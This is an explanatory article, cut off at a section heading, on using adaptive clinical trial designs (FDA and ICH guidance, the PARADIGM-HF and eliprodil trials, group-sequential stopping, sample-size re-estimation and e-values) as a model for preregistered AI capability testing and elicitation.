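# Adaptive clinical trial designs as a model for preregistered AI capability testing

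## What an adaptive trial is and what it means to elicit a capability

A clinical trial is an experiment on patients that tests whether a treatment works. In a conventional trial, the organisers fix the number of patients, the doses and the analysis in advance. In an adaptive trial, they can change some of these while the trial is running, based on its results so far and following rules they wrote beforehand. Medicines regulators have issued guidance on adaptive trials since 2007.

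People who test AI models face a related problem, because a test with a fixed method can miss what a model can do. Developers and outside evaluators want to know what a new model can do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network unaided, because developers' safety policies require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability (a capability threshold). Suppose the plan allows one prompt, no tools and a short answer, and the model fails every task. With a command line and ten times the room to work, the same model might have passed half of them. The tester would then have recorded a false negative by concluding that the model lacks an ability it has.

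Freedom to change the method can also bias the result. A tester might have twenty equally good set-ups of prompts and tools, and a model that has an even chance of solving each of 20 tasks with any of them. The tester tries all twenty and reports the best score. If the runs are independent, there is about a 70% chance that this score is 14 out of 20 or higher, although the model's true average is 10. A tester who wanted a low number could report the worst run instead, and would be just as likely to get 6 or lower. Testers who can also drop awkward tasks, or stop when they like the score, can move the result further.

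Adaptive clinical trials are meant to allow useful changes to a trial while preventing self-serving ones. There appears to be no full published proposal to apply the method to AI capability testing, and the regulators' documents concern only patients, so the parallels drawn here are inferences unless attributed to a named source.

### Terms from trials and terms from AI testing

In a randomised trial, patients are assigned to treatments by chance. For example, a computer might randomly assign 200 of 400 people with high blood pressure to a new pill and the other 200 to a placebo. If the groups later differ, either the pill or luck caused the difference. To account for luck, the analyst starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the analyst tries to disprove. Here, the null hypothesis is that the pill lowers blood pressure no more than the placebo does. The analyst rejects it only when results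 this favourable to the pill would be rare if the hypothesis were true. The threshold for "rare" is typically a probability of 0.025, according to *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines.

A Type I error is the rejection of a null hypothesis that is true, as when a useless pill looks effective because the healthier patients happened to land in its group. The null hypothesis can be true in more than one way (patients may do well or badly on both treatments alike, for example), and the chance of error may differ between those cases. FDA therefore takes the worst one:

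$$\alpha = \max_{\text{scenarios where } H_0 \text{ is true}} P(\text{reject } H_0)$$

Power is the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when the treatment works. If the pill works, and 90 out of 100 repetitions of the trial would reject the null hypothesis, the power is 90%.

Preregistration means filing a time-stamped plan before collecting data. The blood-pressure team might post on a public registry that it will compare average readings after twelve weeks, so readers can check whether the published paper reports that comparison or a more favorable one. Such a plan names an estimand, the exact quantity the study aims to estimate, such as the difference in average blood pressure at twelve weeks among everyone who enrolled.

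In AI testing, elicitation is the work a tester does after training to bring out a model's full ability, such as rewriting the instructions until the model stops misreading the task. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. A simple scaffold repeatedly passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output, until the model finishes or uses up its token budget, the limit on how much text it may read and write during an attempt. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on selected data. For example, a tester might train a finished model on 500 solved hacking puzzles before giving it new ones. Careful testers also improve the elicitation on one set of tasks, the development set, and keep a separate test set for the final score.

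### What counts as adaptive

FDA defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications to one or more aspects of the design", based on data accumulating from the patients in the trial. The organisers get those data through an interim analysis, which FDA defines as any examination of the data while the trial is running. A 1998 guidance document counted only analyses meant to compare treatments. Under the newer definition, a tester who reads a model's failed attempts halfway through an evaluation would be conducting an interim analysis, even if no one computed a score.

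The two main guidance documents use the word "prospectively" slightly differently. For FDA, it means that the organisers fix the details of a change before anyone carries out a comparative analysis, one that separates patients by treatment group, even under coded labels such as A and B. An analysis that pools all the patients and ignores who received what is non-comparative. In principle, then, a team could write an adaptation rule after enrolment had begun, provided that nobody had yet compared the groups. FDA adds that in nearly all situations the rule belongs in the protocol (the trial's governing document) before the trial starts. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and the drug industry agree common standards, is stricter. Its draft *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) uses "prospectively planned" to mean that the protocol contains the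 possible changes before the trial begins.

The leeway would be of little use to AI testers anyway. In a trial with a single group, every look at the outcomes shows how the treatment is doing, so FDA treats any analysis of such a trial's data as equivalent to a comparative one. An evaluation of one model is much like a single-group trial, because anyone who sees the scores sees the result. If FDA's rule for trials were applied to such evaluations, testers would have to finish the plan before the first scored run.

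The ICH definition excludes unplanned modifications, including an amendment that a monitoring committee proposes after surprising interim results. A monitoring committee is an independent group that sees interim results which the people running the trial do not see. The definition also excludes changes based entirely on information from outside the trial, and routine checks on things like enrolment, data quality and patient withdrawals. Some of these changes may still be sensible. If another laboratory publishes a much better scaffold during an evaluation, the testers would be foolish to ignore it, but no rule about the test's own interim results would cover adopting it, because the reason for the change came from outside the test.

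### FDA's four principles

The FDA distinguishes exploratory trials from those intended to provide substantial evidence that a drug works. Trials of the second kind should satisfy four principles whether or not they adapt, though adaptation makes each one harder to satisfy. They should adequately control the chance of erroneous conclusions, produce sufficiently reliable estimates, have a completely prespecified design, and maintain their integrity.

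Erroneous conclusions become more likely when a trial's design allows extra chances to find a favourable result. If a trial tests for success at the halfway point and again at the end, each time at the usual 0.025 level, the overall chance of a Type I error exceeds 2.5%. FDA describes a less obvious case, in which a team looks at all patients and at one subgroup halfway through, continues with whichever shows the larger effect, and then analyses the chosen group at the ordinary level with the early data included. This also raises the error rate, even though the team runs only one final test. According to ICH, when a trial changes its sample size based on the treatment effect estimated so far, failing to account for the change in the analysis can more than double the chance of a Type I error. Adaptations based on pooled data, by contrast, generally have little or no effect on that chance.

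Statisticians can derive the corrected significance levels for simple designs from theory, but for complicated designs they often have to use simulation. They write the adaptation rules into a computer program, simulate thousands of trials of a drug that does nothing, and count how many end in success. Repeating this with a drug that works gives the power. A design's operating characteristics are its error rates, power, expected size and bias over many hypothetical repetitions. A tester could simulate an elicitation plan in the same way, but the results would depend on assumptions about how much different scaffolds change a model's scores, which are harder to defend than assumptions about random assignment.

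FDA's first principle also covers wrongly concluding that a drug does not work, but drug regulation puts its strictest numerical limit on false claims of success. In a safety evaluation, the more dangerous error is usually the false negative, which means missing an ability the model has. This is a reason to consider reversing the null hypothesis, so that testers presume the ability is present unless they can disprove it.

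Reliable estimation is a separate matter, because a trial can reach the right verdict and still report the wrong size of effect. As in the best-of-twenty example above, choosing a result because it is high selects for good luck as well as merit, and the luck inflates the reported figure. ICH notes that trials that stop early for success have this problem because they tend to stop when the data are extreme. FDA warns that the overestimate spreads to secondary outcomes correlated with the main one, and that confidence intervals may contain the true value less often than they should. Corrections exist for only some designs, and FDA concedes that statisticians have studied this bias less than they have studied inflated Type I error. Where no correction exists, FDA advises working out how large the bias could be and presenting the effect estimate with suitable cautions.

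In FDA's account, prespecification covers the number and timing of the interim analyses, the type of adaptation, the statistical methods, and the adaptation rule, which is the specific algorithm that determines which interim result leads to which change. One reason to prespecify is that many adaptations may have no valid statistical correction if the team improvised the decision, because the statistician cannot work out what the team would have done had the data come out differently. Prespecification also helps outsiders trust the trial. If a committee that has seen the comparative results enlarges a trial, outsiders will wonder why, and an exact formula written beforehand explains the decision.

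Even so, both bodies leave room for judgment. FDA accepts that a monitoring committee may sometimes depart from the algorithm, and asks that the plan allow for this, list the considerations that might lead to it, and use tests that remain valid if it happens. ICH gives the example of a trial meant to choose between two doses by their efficacy, in which the interim data show the doses to be about equally effective but reveal an unexpected safety concern with the higher one. Following the rule blindly would then be a mistake. The set of possible questions must still stay fixed, so if a trial will choose its estimand midway, ICH wants every candidate fully specified at the start. AI testers might find this kind of prespecification easier to accept than a strict one, since much of elicitation consists of reading transcripts and making judgment calls.

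The fourth principle, integrity, concerns what people do once they know how a trial is going. Investigators who hear of a weak early result may take it as proof of failure and put less effort into keeping patients in the study, which leaves gaps in the data. If doctors and patients learn that the organisers have raised the target sample size, they may infer that the drug is disappointing, and enrolment may slow. Statisticians generally cannot correct such effects afterwards. The FDA therefore strongly recommends, for every trial, that only qualified people who are independent of those running it see the comparative interim results.

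Testers might put in less effort after an early run goes badly, though the model presumably does not. A team that sees low early scores may decide that the model is weak and stop improving the scaffold, and a developer that would rather not cross a capability threshold has a reason to stop there. The fourth principle is therefore at least as relevant to AI testing as the statistical ones, but it is awkward to apply because the people doing the elicitation usually have to see results to improve anything.

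The E20 draft keeps these four concerns and adds a requirement about the whole research programme. ICH wants the number and complexity of adaptations limited in confirmatory trials, the late trials meant to establish that a treatment works. An adaptive design should generally not replace earlier exploratory studies. For example, a company that never ran a proper trial across a range of doses cannot make up for it by choosing between two doses in its final trial.

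### How the guidance developed

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, published a reflection paper on adaptive designs in 2007. FDA issued a draft guidance in 2010 and the final version, quoted above, in November 2019. The final version is not binding, so companies may take another approach if it meets the legal requirements. FDA encourages them to discuss their designs with its reviewers early.

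Also in November 2019, ICH proposed a common international guideline. The *E20 Final Concept Paper* (2019) said that definitions were sometimes inconsistent, that there were no shared principles for designing and interpreting adaptive trials, and that regulators had no common expectations about the documents a company should supply. A company planning one trial for several regions could not be sure that the same design would satisfy every regulator. ICH's members endorsed a draft guideline more than five years later, on 25 June 2025, and released it for public comment.

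Industry liked the draft guideline overall but disliked its requirement that an adaptive design have a "clear and compelling justification", including a comparison of its operating characteristics with those of alternatives, such as non-adaptive designs. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that companies and EU industry groups told EMA this appears to take more effort than justifying a non-adaptive design. EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* also records requests for more worked examples and for explicit recognition of newer formats such as platform trials, which can add and drop treatments under one standing protocol.

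The complaint about justification has some force. A fixed design also rests on guesses, such as how variable patients will be or how many will fall ill, and the organisers cannot correct a wrong guess once the trial is under way. ICH makes this point itself when it lists the advantages of adapting. A company that picks a fixed sample size from poor information also takes a risk, but the draft does not require it to defend that risk in the same terms. ICH in effect replies that adaptations differ, since a well-planned interim analysis for early stopping, with an independent committee, may add minimal uncertainty, while changing several features at once may add a great deal. Requiring more justification for more complex adaptations would answer most of the objection. The draft's reasoning already suggests this approach, although its general rule does not.

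E20's status was uncertain in early December 2026. The ICH assembly finalised an annex on good clinical practice in Rio de Janeiro in June 2026, but *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) does not name E20 among the guidelines making progress. The assembly met again in Prague on 17 and 18 November. GMP Publishing's *ICH* news page says that the meeting adopted a guideline on the stability testing of medicines "among other things" but does not mention E20, so whether E20 advanced there was unconfirmed. The draft states that it does not supersede regional guidance until ICH agrees a final version, so on the available evidence FDA's 2019 text remains the working document in the United States.

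### Why AI testers change methods midway

A capability test is meant to measure what a model could do with good support, but testers rarely know in advance what good support is for a model they have just received. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that a tool crashed, the instructions were ambiguous, the model declined to attempt the task, or the token budget ran out before it finished. Testers look at the attempts to find out which, then fix what they can and run the test again. Even after fixing the obvious faults, they have reason to keep looking for better methods, since users may find one within weeks of a model's release, and a safety decision based on the weaker method would then be out of date. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has published guidelines on this kind of work. The table pairs the main adaptations that FDA discusses with changes of this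 kind. The right-hand column is an analogy, and some of the pairs match only loosely. For example, extra patients give a more precise estimate of the same effect, while a bigger token budget can change what the model is able to do.

| Planned change in a trial | What it looks like in medicine | Possible counterpart in an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | The trial ends once the drug has clearly succeeded, or under a futility rule, when a positive result looks unlikely | Testers stop once the model has clearly passed the threshold, or once further elicitation has stopped raising its score |
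| Sample size | The organisers enrol more patients because outcomes vary more than they expected | Testers add tasks, attempts per task or tokens per attempt |
| Patient population | Enrolment narrows to a subgroup that seems to benefit most | Testing narrows to the type of task on which the model looks strongest |
| Choice of treatment arm | One of several doses goes forward to the second stage | Testers compare several scaffolds on a development set and take one to the test set |
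| New treatment arm | A new drug joins a trial already under way | A fine-tuned version of the model joins the evaluation |
| Patient allocation | New patients become more likely to receive the treatment that is doing better | More of the remaining attempts go to the set-up that is doing better |
| Endpoint (the outcome that decides the trial) | The trial switches to another outcome measure named in the plan | Scoring switches from complete solutions to partial credit |
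| Several features at once | The trial changes its dose and its sample size at the same interim analysis | Testers change the scaffold, the token budget and the set of tasks together |

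## Stopping at planned looks: the PARADIGM-HF heart failure trial

The simplest planned change to a trial is to end it early. The FDA's guidance uses PARADIGM-HF, a heart failure trial, as an example. From December 2009 to November 2012, doctors at 1,043 centres in 47 countries recruited patients whose hearts pumped too weakly. A computer randomly assigned 8,442 of them either to enalapril, a standard drug, or to LCZ696, a new combination drug from Novartis, which paid for the trial. The primary outcome was death from cardiovascular causes or a first hospital stay for heart failure.

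In a trial like this, statistical power depends directly on how many patients die or go to hospital, and only indirectly on how many enrol. In *Angiotensin–Neprilysin Inhibition versus Enalapril in Heart Failure*, McMurray, Packer and colleagues (2014) estimated that they would need to follow about 8,000 patients for 34 months. They expected 1,229 cardiovascular deaths in that time, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 15% reduction in the risk of such deaths. They also expected 2,410 patients to have a primary event.

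An independent monitoring committee planned to compare the two groups after one third, one half and two thirds of the expected events. Stopping the trial required a one-sided p-value (the chance of a result at least this favourable if the new drug were no better) below 0.0001 at the first look, or below 0.001 at the second or third. Cardiovascular deaths and the primary outcome both had to meet that standard.

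The results crossed the boundary at the third look, and the monitoring committee told the two lead investigators on 28 March 2014. The trial's executive committee voted to stop, and Novartis agreed. By the cut-off date of 31 March, half the patients had been in the trial for 27 months or more. Of the 4,187 patients in the LCZ696 analysis, 914 (21.8%) had a primary event, against 1,117 of 4,212 (26.5%) on enalapril. The hazard ratio was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.87), meaning that at any given time patients on LCZ696 had events at about 80% of the rate in the enalapril group. Cardiovascular causes killed 13.3% of the LCZ696 group and 16.5% of the enalapril group. Enrolment had ended 16 months before, so stopping early shortened the trial but did not reduce the number of patients enrolled.

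### What a second look costs

Each look at the results is another chance for a useless drug to appear effective by luck. Testing such a drug both halfway and at the end, at the usual 0.025 level, raises the Type I error above 2.5%. At each test, the team calculates a statistic called z, the difference between the groups divided by the typical size of a chance difference, and declares success if z exceeds 1.96. Either test alone would produce a false success in 2.5% of trials.

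The combined error is less than 5%, because the final analysis includes the data from the first half, and a trial that was lucky halfway is often still lucky at the end. The correlation between the two z values is the square root of one half, about 0.71. With that correlation, both exceed 1.96 in about 0.85% of trials, which the sum would otherwise count twice:

$$P(Z_1 > 1.96 \text{ or } Z_2 > 1.96) \approx 0.025 + 0.025 - 0.0085 = 0.0415$$

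So the team would approve a useless drug about 4% of the time. Five equally spaced looks would raise this to about 7%, and a team that had unlimited patients and kept looking would be certain to declare success eventually.

The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very strict and loosens as data accumulate. The thresholds for two equally spaced looks are as follows.

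| Rule | z needed halfway (one-sided p) | z needed at the end (one-sided p) | Overall Type I error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.96 (0.025) | 1.96 (0.025) | about 4.15% |
| Pocock | 2.18 (0.0147) | 2.18 (0.0147) | 2.5% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 2.80 (0.0026) | 1.98 (0.0240) | 2.5% |

Which rule is better depends on how much the team values an early finish. If a trial has 90% power and the drug works as well as the team assumed, Pocock's rule would end the trial halfway about 59% of the time, and the O'Brien–Fleming rule about 31% of the time. But to keep its power, a trial under Pocock's rule needs a maximum size about 10% larger than a trial with no interim look, while the O'Brien–Fleming rule adds less than 1%. Under Pocock's rule, a final z of 2.1 would also count as a failure, though it would have been a success without the halfway look. The FDA estimates that a single O'Brien–Fleming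 look reduces the average sample size by roughly 15%.

The PARADIGM-HF boundaries for the three early looks were so strict that they left nearly all of the permitted 2.5% chance of a false success for the final analysis. Even if the chances of a false success at the early looks simply added up, they would total 0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.001, or 0.21%.

### Spending the error, and why the next look must stay put

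Both classic rules assume that the team fixes the number and timing of the looks in advance. In practice, committees meet on calendar dates, and patients may fall ill faster or more slowly than anyone predicted. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this problem in 1983 by treating the Type I error as a budget. The team chooses a function α(t) in advance, where t is the fraction of the planned events that have occurred. The function starts at zero and reaches 0.025 at the end of the trial. At look number k, the statistician sets the threshold c so that, if the drug is useless,

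$$P(\text{no earlier crossing, and } Z_k > c_k) = \alpha(t_k) - \alpha(t_{k-1})$$

With the simple function α(t) = 0.025t, a look at the halfway point spends 0.0125, and the threshold is 2.24. If the meeting is delayed until 60% of the events have occurred, the look spends 0.015, which leaves less for later looks. The total is 0.025 in both cases.

This flexibility does not extend to scheduling looks based on the results. Suppose the committee finds a z of 2.2 at the halfway look, just short of the required 2.24, and brings its next meeting forward to catch the result while it is still high. FDA says this would not be appropriate. If the drug is useless, the 2.2 is luck, and later patients' data will tend to lower it. Looks added after near misses fall in the trials where a false success is most likely. The formula assumes that the timing does not depend on the results, so the real error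 rate can exceed 2.5%. FDA therefore wants a target number of looks, an approximate schedule, and a procedure for changing them using only information unrelated to the treatment effect, such as the speed of enrolment.

A tester could easily make the equivalent mistake in an AI evaluation without noticing. For example, they might run fifty more tasks because a model is just short of a threshold, when they would have stopped if the score had been further away.

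### Why early stopping exaggerates the effect

Stopping on extreme data biases the estimated effect even when the boundary is correct. In the earlier example of a trial with 90% power and one O'Brien–Fleming look, z averages about 2.3 at the halfway point if the drug is exactly as good as the team assumed. The trial stops there only if z reaches 2.8, so every trial that stops halfway overestimates the effect by at least a fifth, and the average overestimate among them is about 50%. The trials that continue have weaker first-half results, and their estimates are about 11% too low on average. Across all repetitions, the estimate averages about 8% too high.

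PARADIGM-HF was less exposed to this problem because it stopped late. By the cut-off date, 2,031 patients had had a primary event, 84% of the planned number, and 1,251 had died of cardiovascular causes, slightly more than the 1,229 deaths the design required for the whole trial. The hazard ratio of 0.80 may still exaggerate the benefit, but its confidence interval includes the 15% reduction the trial was designed to detect.

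Statistical methods can reduce or remove the bias in trials with planned looks for early stopping, and ICH wants companies to choose one in advance. When a trial stops early, ICH also asks for results from both the interim analysis and all the data that arrived while staff were checking records. A large difference between the two sets of results needs an explanation.

Stopping early also leaves less evidence about side effects and particular groups of patients. The FDA notes that sponsors typically use early stopping only when there are compelling ethical reasons, as in trials that measure survival, or when the stopping rule requires highly persuasive results. Trials can also stop for futility, but the rules for doing so raise different problems.

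### Stopping an AI test when the score is precise enough

Cost gives AI evaluators a similar reason to stop early. A suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five attempts per item takes a million model calls (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). Evaluators commonly run every item the same number of times, even after the average has settled. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on making such tests cheaper, including a group on methods that stop the test once the answer is clear.

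Some of these methods come directly from clinical trials. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's rule to existing records of 206 models that answer questions about images, using a software package popular with trial statisticians. They started with 600 items and checked the results after each additional 100. They needed about 20% of the items for an uncertainty of ±2.5 points on a 100-point scale, and about half for ±1.5 points. Halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as much data.

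The savings are smaller when two models have similar scores. Arviv and colleagues found that pairs more than two points apart usually needed less than 40% of the items, while pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full set. One of their rules, which stops the test once the score is confidently above or below a fixed line, is close to what a safety evaluator would want. They say a user can stop for any reason without losing the guarantee, but this is true only at the scheduled checks, because their method assumes that the number of checks was fixed in advance. They measured the savings but not how often the procedure reached a false conclusion.

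Pilditch, who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute, took a Bayesian approach, which starts with a probability distribution for an AI model's true success rate and updates it after each result. The software stops the test when the 97% credible interval, the range that has a 97% probability of containing the true rate under the updated distribution, is less than five percentage points wide. If the interval stops narrowing, a second rule can end the test. The updated distribution depends on the starting distribution and the data, not on why the tester stopped, so this approach needs no Pocock-style correction.

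To test the software, Pilditch ran nine evaluations in full, each with about 200 items and ten attempts per item, and recorded where the software would have stopped each one. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and 81% on average. The scores at those points differed from the full scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1.

In a separate simulation of right-or-wrong scoring, however, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to limited sample sizes and notes that the stopping rule ensures that the interval is narrow, but not that it contains the true value. That may be acceptable for a research leaderboard, but a safety decision close to a capability threshold would need more reliable intervals. This is a good reason to simulate the whole procedure before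 relying on it, as FDA recommends for many Bayesian trials.

Stopping early is especially risky when a model almost always fails. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has more than a one-in-three chance of failing 100 times in a row, and the run of failures will look like a precise score of zero. If a developer can make thousands of attempts, a 1% success rate may matter a great deal. Pilditch's software therefore requires an interval five times narrower when the estimated success rate is below 1%. None of the nine evaluations triggered this safeguard, since the weakest model scored about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately. Items must also appear in random order, or an early stop could leave out the hardest ones.

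Automatic stopping could also help protect trial integrity. PARADIGM-HF needed an independent committee to keep the comparative results from the investigators. An AI evaluator could instead have the software check the boundary and display only "continue" or "stop", so the people running the test would not see the score until the end.

### E-values and checking after every result

Anytime-valid methods allow a tester to check after every result and stop at any time. An ordinary confidence interval does not allow this, because its guarantee applies at a sample size chosen in advance and may fail if the data influence when the tester stops, as Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

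The basic tool is the e-value, a number calculated from the data that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One way to understand it is as the result of a bet against the null hypothesis. The tester starts with one unit of money and multiplies it by a new e-value after each result. If the null hypothesis is true, the odds are fair or worse, so the tester cannot expect to get rich. For any error rate α,

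$$P(\text{the running total ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \leq \alpha$$

With α at 0.05, the tester rejects the null hypothesis if the total ever reaches 20. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of that happening is at most 5%, however many times the tester checks.

For example, suppose the null hypothesis is that a model succeeds in at most 10% of attempts. The tester could multiply the total by 5.5 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure. At a true success rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. Starting from a total of 1, two successes in a row bring it to about 30, and the tester can stop and conclude that the model does better than 10%.

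A cautious safety evaluator might reverse the null hypothesis and presume that the model solves at least 10% of attempts. A fair bet then multiplies the total by 1.1 after each failure and by 0.1 after each success, so the tester would need 32 failures in a row to reach 20. Even with a method that allows stopping at any time, ruling out an ability can take many more attempts than showing that it is present.

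Testers can turn the same idea into a confidence sequence, a series of ranges with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true score. After each result, testers keep every candidate score that the bets have not yet ruled out. Hsu and Shekhar also tried to shrink these ranges faster by using earlier models' records to choose the most informative question next, but picking questions at random worked better on some datasets.

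Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, applied e-values to leaderboards, which rank models by their average scores. They aimed to limit the chance of ever wrongly declaring one model better than another to 5%, across all pairs of models and all updates. In simulations with ten models, their method stayed within this limit, while uncorrected comparisons of average scores and two methods designed for a fixed number of runs exceeded it.

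They then compared ten real models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their method settled 41 of the 45 pairs after two complete runs, while the fastest competing method with the same guarantee needed six. The guarantee depends on the runs being independent, which nobody can confirm from the scores alone. If two runs share a cache of stored answers, for instance, the second adds less evidence than it appears to.

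### Precise scores from a poor set-up

All these methods estimate how a model performs with a particular set-up. Gao and colleagues explicitly define a model's score for a fixed benchmark and a fixed protocol, which includes the prompts, tools and grading rules. If a tester gives the model a better tool, the score they are estimating changes, and they cannot estimate the new score by running more items with the old tool.

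Pilditch got low, middling and high scores on a writing benchmark by limiting the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens per answer (a token is a word or part of a word). The stopping rule worked in all three cases, and its largest saving, 97%, came at the 50-token limit. The resulting score was precise and agreed closely with the full run, but it was a poor measure of how well the model could write. A safety evaluation could have the same problem if its scaffold cuts the model off too soon, and the narrow interval might make the false negative more convincing.

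A tester also cannot improve the scaffold halfway through and keep counting, because the combined average would describe neither version and Pilditch's method assumes that the model's behaviour stays consistent during the test. A tester who changes the scaffold should start a new count and report both sets of results. Trying several scaffolds and keeping the best score also biases the result, and these stopping rules do not correct that bias. The rules are therefore most useful after elicitation is finished and the set-up is frozen, when the remaining decision is how many items to run.

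## Enlarging a test midway: the eliprodil trial and AISI's token budgets

A trial can also turn out to be too small, because the right size depends on facts that the organisers may learn only from their patients. The FDA illustrates this with a trial of eliprodil, a drug that blocks the NMDA receptor, a channel that brain cells use to signal to each other. Between 1993 and 1996, doctors enrolled 452 people with severe head injuries and randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo.

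Six months later, each patient fell into one of three categories: good recovery, moderate disability, or a worst category that combined severe disability, a vegetative state and death. To set the sample size, the statisticians had to guess the share of patients in each category and how strongly a patient's condition on arrival would predict the outcome. *Sample Size Review in a Head Injury Trial with Ordered Categorical Responses* (Bolland, Sooriyarachchi and Whitehead, 1998) explains that the statisticians were unsure of both. They therefore planned to review the sample size partway through, using pooled data that did not show who had received the drug. After reviewing outcomes for the first 93 patients, they raised the target from 400 to 450.

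With outcomes from 93 patients, researchers can detect a badly wrong guess about the proportions but cannot estimate them precisely. If half of the 93 recover well, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

### A worked example

The recovery rate on placebo is what statisticians call a nuisance parameter. Nobody runs the trial to learn it, but it affects how many patients the trial needs. The arithmetic is easier with two outcomes than with three, so suppose that patients either recover well or do not. For a one-sided Type I error of 2.5% and 80% power, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

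$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_C(1-p_C) + p_T(1-p_T)}{(p_T - p_C)^2}$$

Here p_C is the share of patients who recover well on placebo, and p_T is the share who recover well on the drug. The 1.96 sets the Type I error and the 0.84 sets the power. The numerator measures how much outcomes vary by chance, which is greatest when about half the patients recover well.

Suppose the team expects 20% of placebo patients to recover well and wants to detect an improvement to 30%. The formula gives 291 patients per group, or 582 in all. Once 150 patients have reached six months, the team finds that 60 of them (40%) have recovered well, compared with the roughly 25% it expected across both groups. If the drug does add ten percentage points, the true rates are probably nearer 35% and 45%, and the formula now gives 373 per group, or 746 in all. With only 582, the trial would have had about 70% power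 instead of 80%.

These numbers are realistic for head injuries. *Brain tissue oxygen monitoring for severe traumatic brain injury*, the protocol of another trial, assumes that 50% of control patients will do well and is designed to detect a rise to 60%. Its required sample size is 816 patients, slightly more than the 770 from the simple formula.

### Why pooled data barely affect the Type I error

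False successes were a concern in this field. Maas, Steyerberg and colleagues reviewed trials of drugs meant to protect the brain after a head injury, and none had shown a benefit in the general population of severely injured patients. When most candidate drugs fail, a trial method that lets ineffective ones through does a lot of harm.

Enlarging a trial on pooled data does not do this. The team in the example knows that 60 of 150 patients recovered, but not how many of the 60 took the drug. With 75 patients in each group, the split might be 34 on the drug and 26 on placebo, or the other way round. If the drug has no effect, both splits are equally likely, and both lead to the same new sample size. The decision to enlarge therefore doesn't depend on whether the drug group had a lucky start, and the final test still gives a false success about 2.5% of the time. Bolland and colleagues checked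 this for the eliprodil design by simulation before the trial began, and also confirmed that the review would preserve the trial's power.

With a continuous outcome such as a symptom score, the pooled variance depends slightly on the difference between the groups' averages, so it can leak a little information about that difference. If the standard deviation within each group is 10 points and the two averages differ by 3, the pooled variance is 100 + 3²/4 = 102.25. The extra 2.25 hardly changes the sample size and does not show which group is ahead.

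The argument is weaker for non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. Under their null hypothesis the groups differ, so the two splits are no longer equally likely. FDA and ICH warn that the Type I error rate can rise in these trials, though FDA describes the potential increase as limited.

### Enlarging a trial because the effect looks small

Sometimes the organisers are unsure how well the drug works and want to add patients if the benefit looks smaller than they had hoped. They then have to compare the groups, which can more than double the Type I error rate if they don't correct for it.

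Suppose that 200 patients have finished, the plan calls for 200 more, and the drug is useless. If the groups are level at the halfway look (z = 0), continuing as planned gives only about a 0.3% chance of a false success, because the second half's results would have to favour the drug strongly by chance. But if the team enrols several thousand more patients, the first 200 barely affect the result, and the chance rises back towards 2.5%. If luck has instead favoured the drug and z is 1.8, enrolling the planned 200 patients gives a 17% chance of a false success. Enrolling only 37 gives 22%, because so few patients are less likely to cancel the early luck.

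A team that always picked the most favourable size, and declared success at once if z exceeded 1.96 at the halfway look, would have an overall Type I error of

$$0.025 + \tfrac{1}{4}e^{-1.96^2/2} \approx 0.062$$

This is about two and a half times the intended rate. A common, simple correction for two analyses is to halve the significance level (the Bonferroni method). FDA notes that this would not be enough, and by the same calculation the error rate would still be about 3.3%.

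A better correction fixes the weight of each half before the trial starts:

$$Z = \sqrt{0.5}\,Z_1 + \sqrt{0.5}\,Z_2$$

Z₁ comes only from patients in the first half and Z₂ only from those in the second. If the drug has no effect, Z₂ has the same distribution whatever Z₁ was and however many patients the team adds, so Z exceeds 1.96 in 2.5% of trials. But if the second half grows to 600 patients, those 600 together still get no more weight than the first 200.

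ICH recommends these methods, which let the monitoring committee depart from the planned rule, and recommends stating the smallest and largest allowed trial sizes in the protocol. It also notes that an enlarged trial can reach statistical significance with a weaker effect. Making a trial four times as large roughly halves the smallest difference that will be significant, so the sponsor needs to decide beforehand how small a benefit would still matter to patients.

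### How the new size can reveal the result

Organisers have to tell hospitals whether to keep recruiting, and doing so can reveal the interim result. Suppose a trial planned 400 patients to detect a ten-point benefit, and its rule sets the new total at 400 × (10/d)², where d is the benefit observed so far. If the organisers announce a new total of 625, anyone who knows the rule can calculate that the observed benefit is eight points, and recruitment may slow.

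ICH suggests limiting the rule to a few possible sizes, so that a wide range of results leads to the same change. If a trial can have only 400 or 600 patients, and grows to 600 for any observed benefit between 5 and 9 points, announcing the increase reveals only that the benefit is in that range. Organisers can also keep the rule in a confidential appendix to the monitoring committee's charter, or give each hospital its own recruitment target without disclosing the total. The eliprodil trial's new target of 450 depended on pooled data, so even someone who knew the formula could not have used it to tell whether patients on the drug were doing better.

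### What larger token budgets revealed

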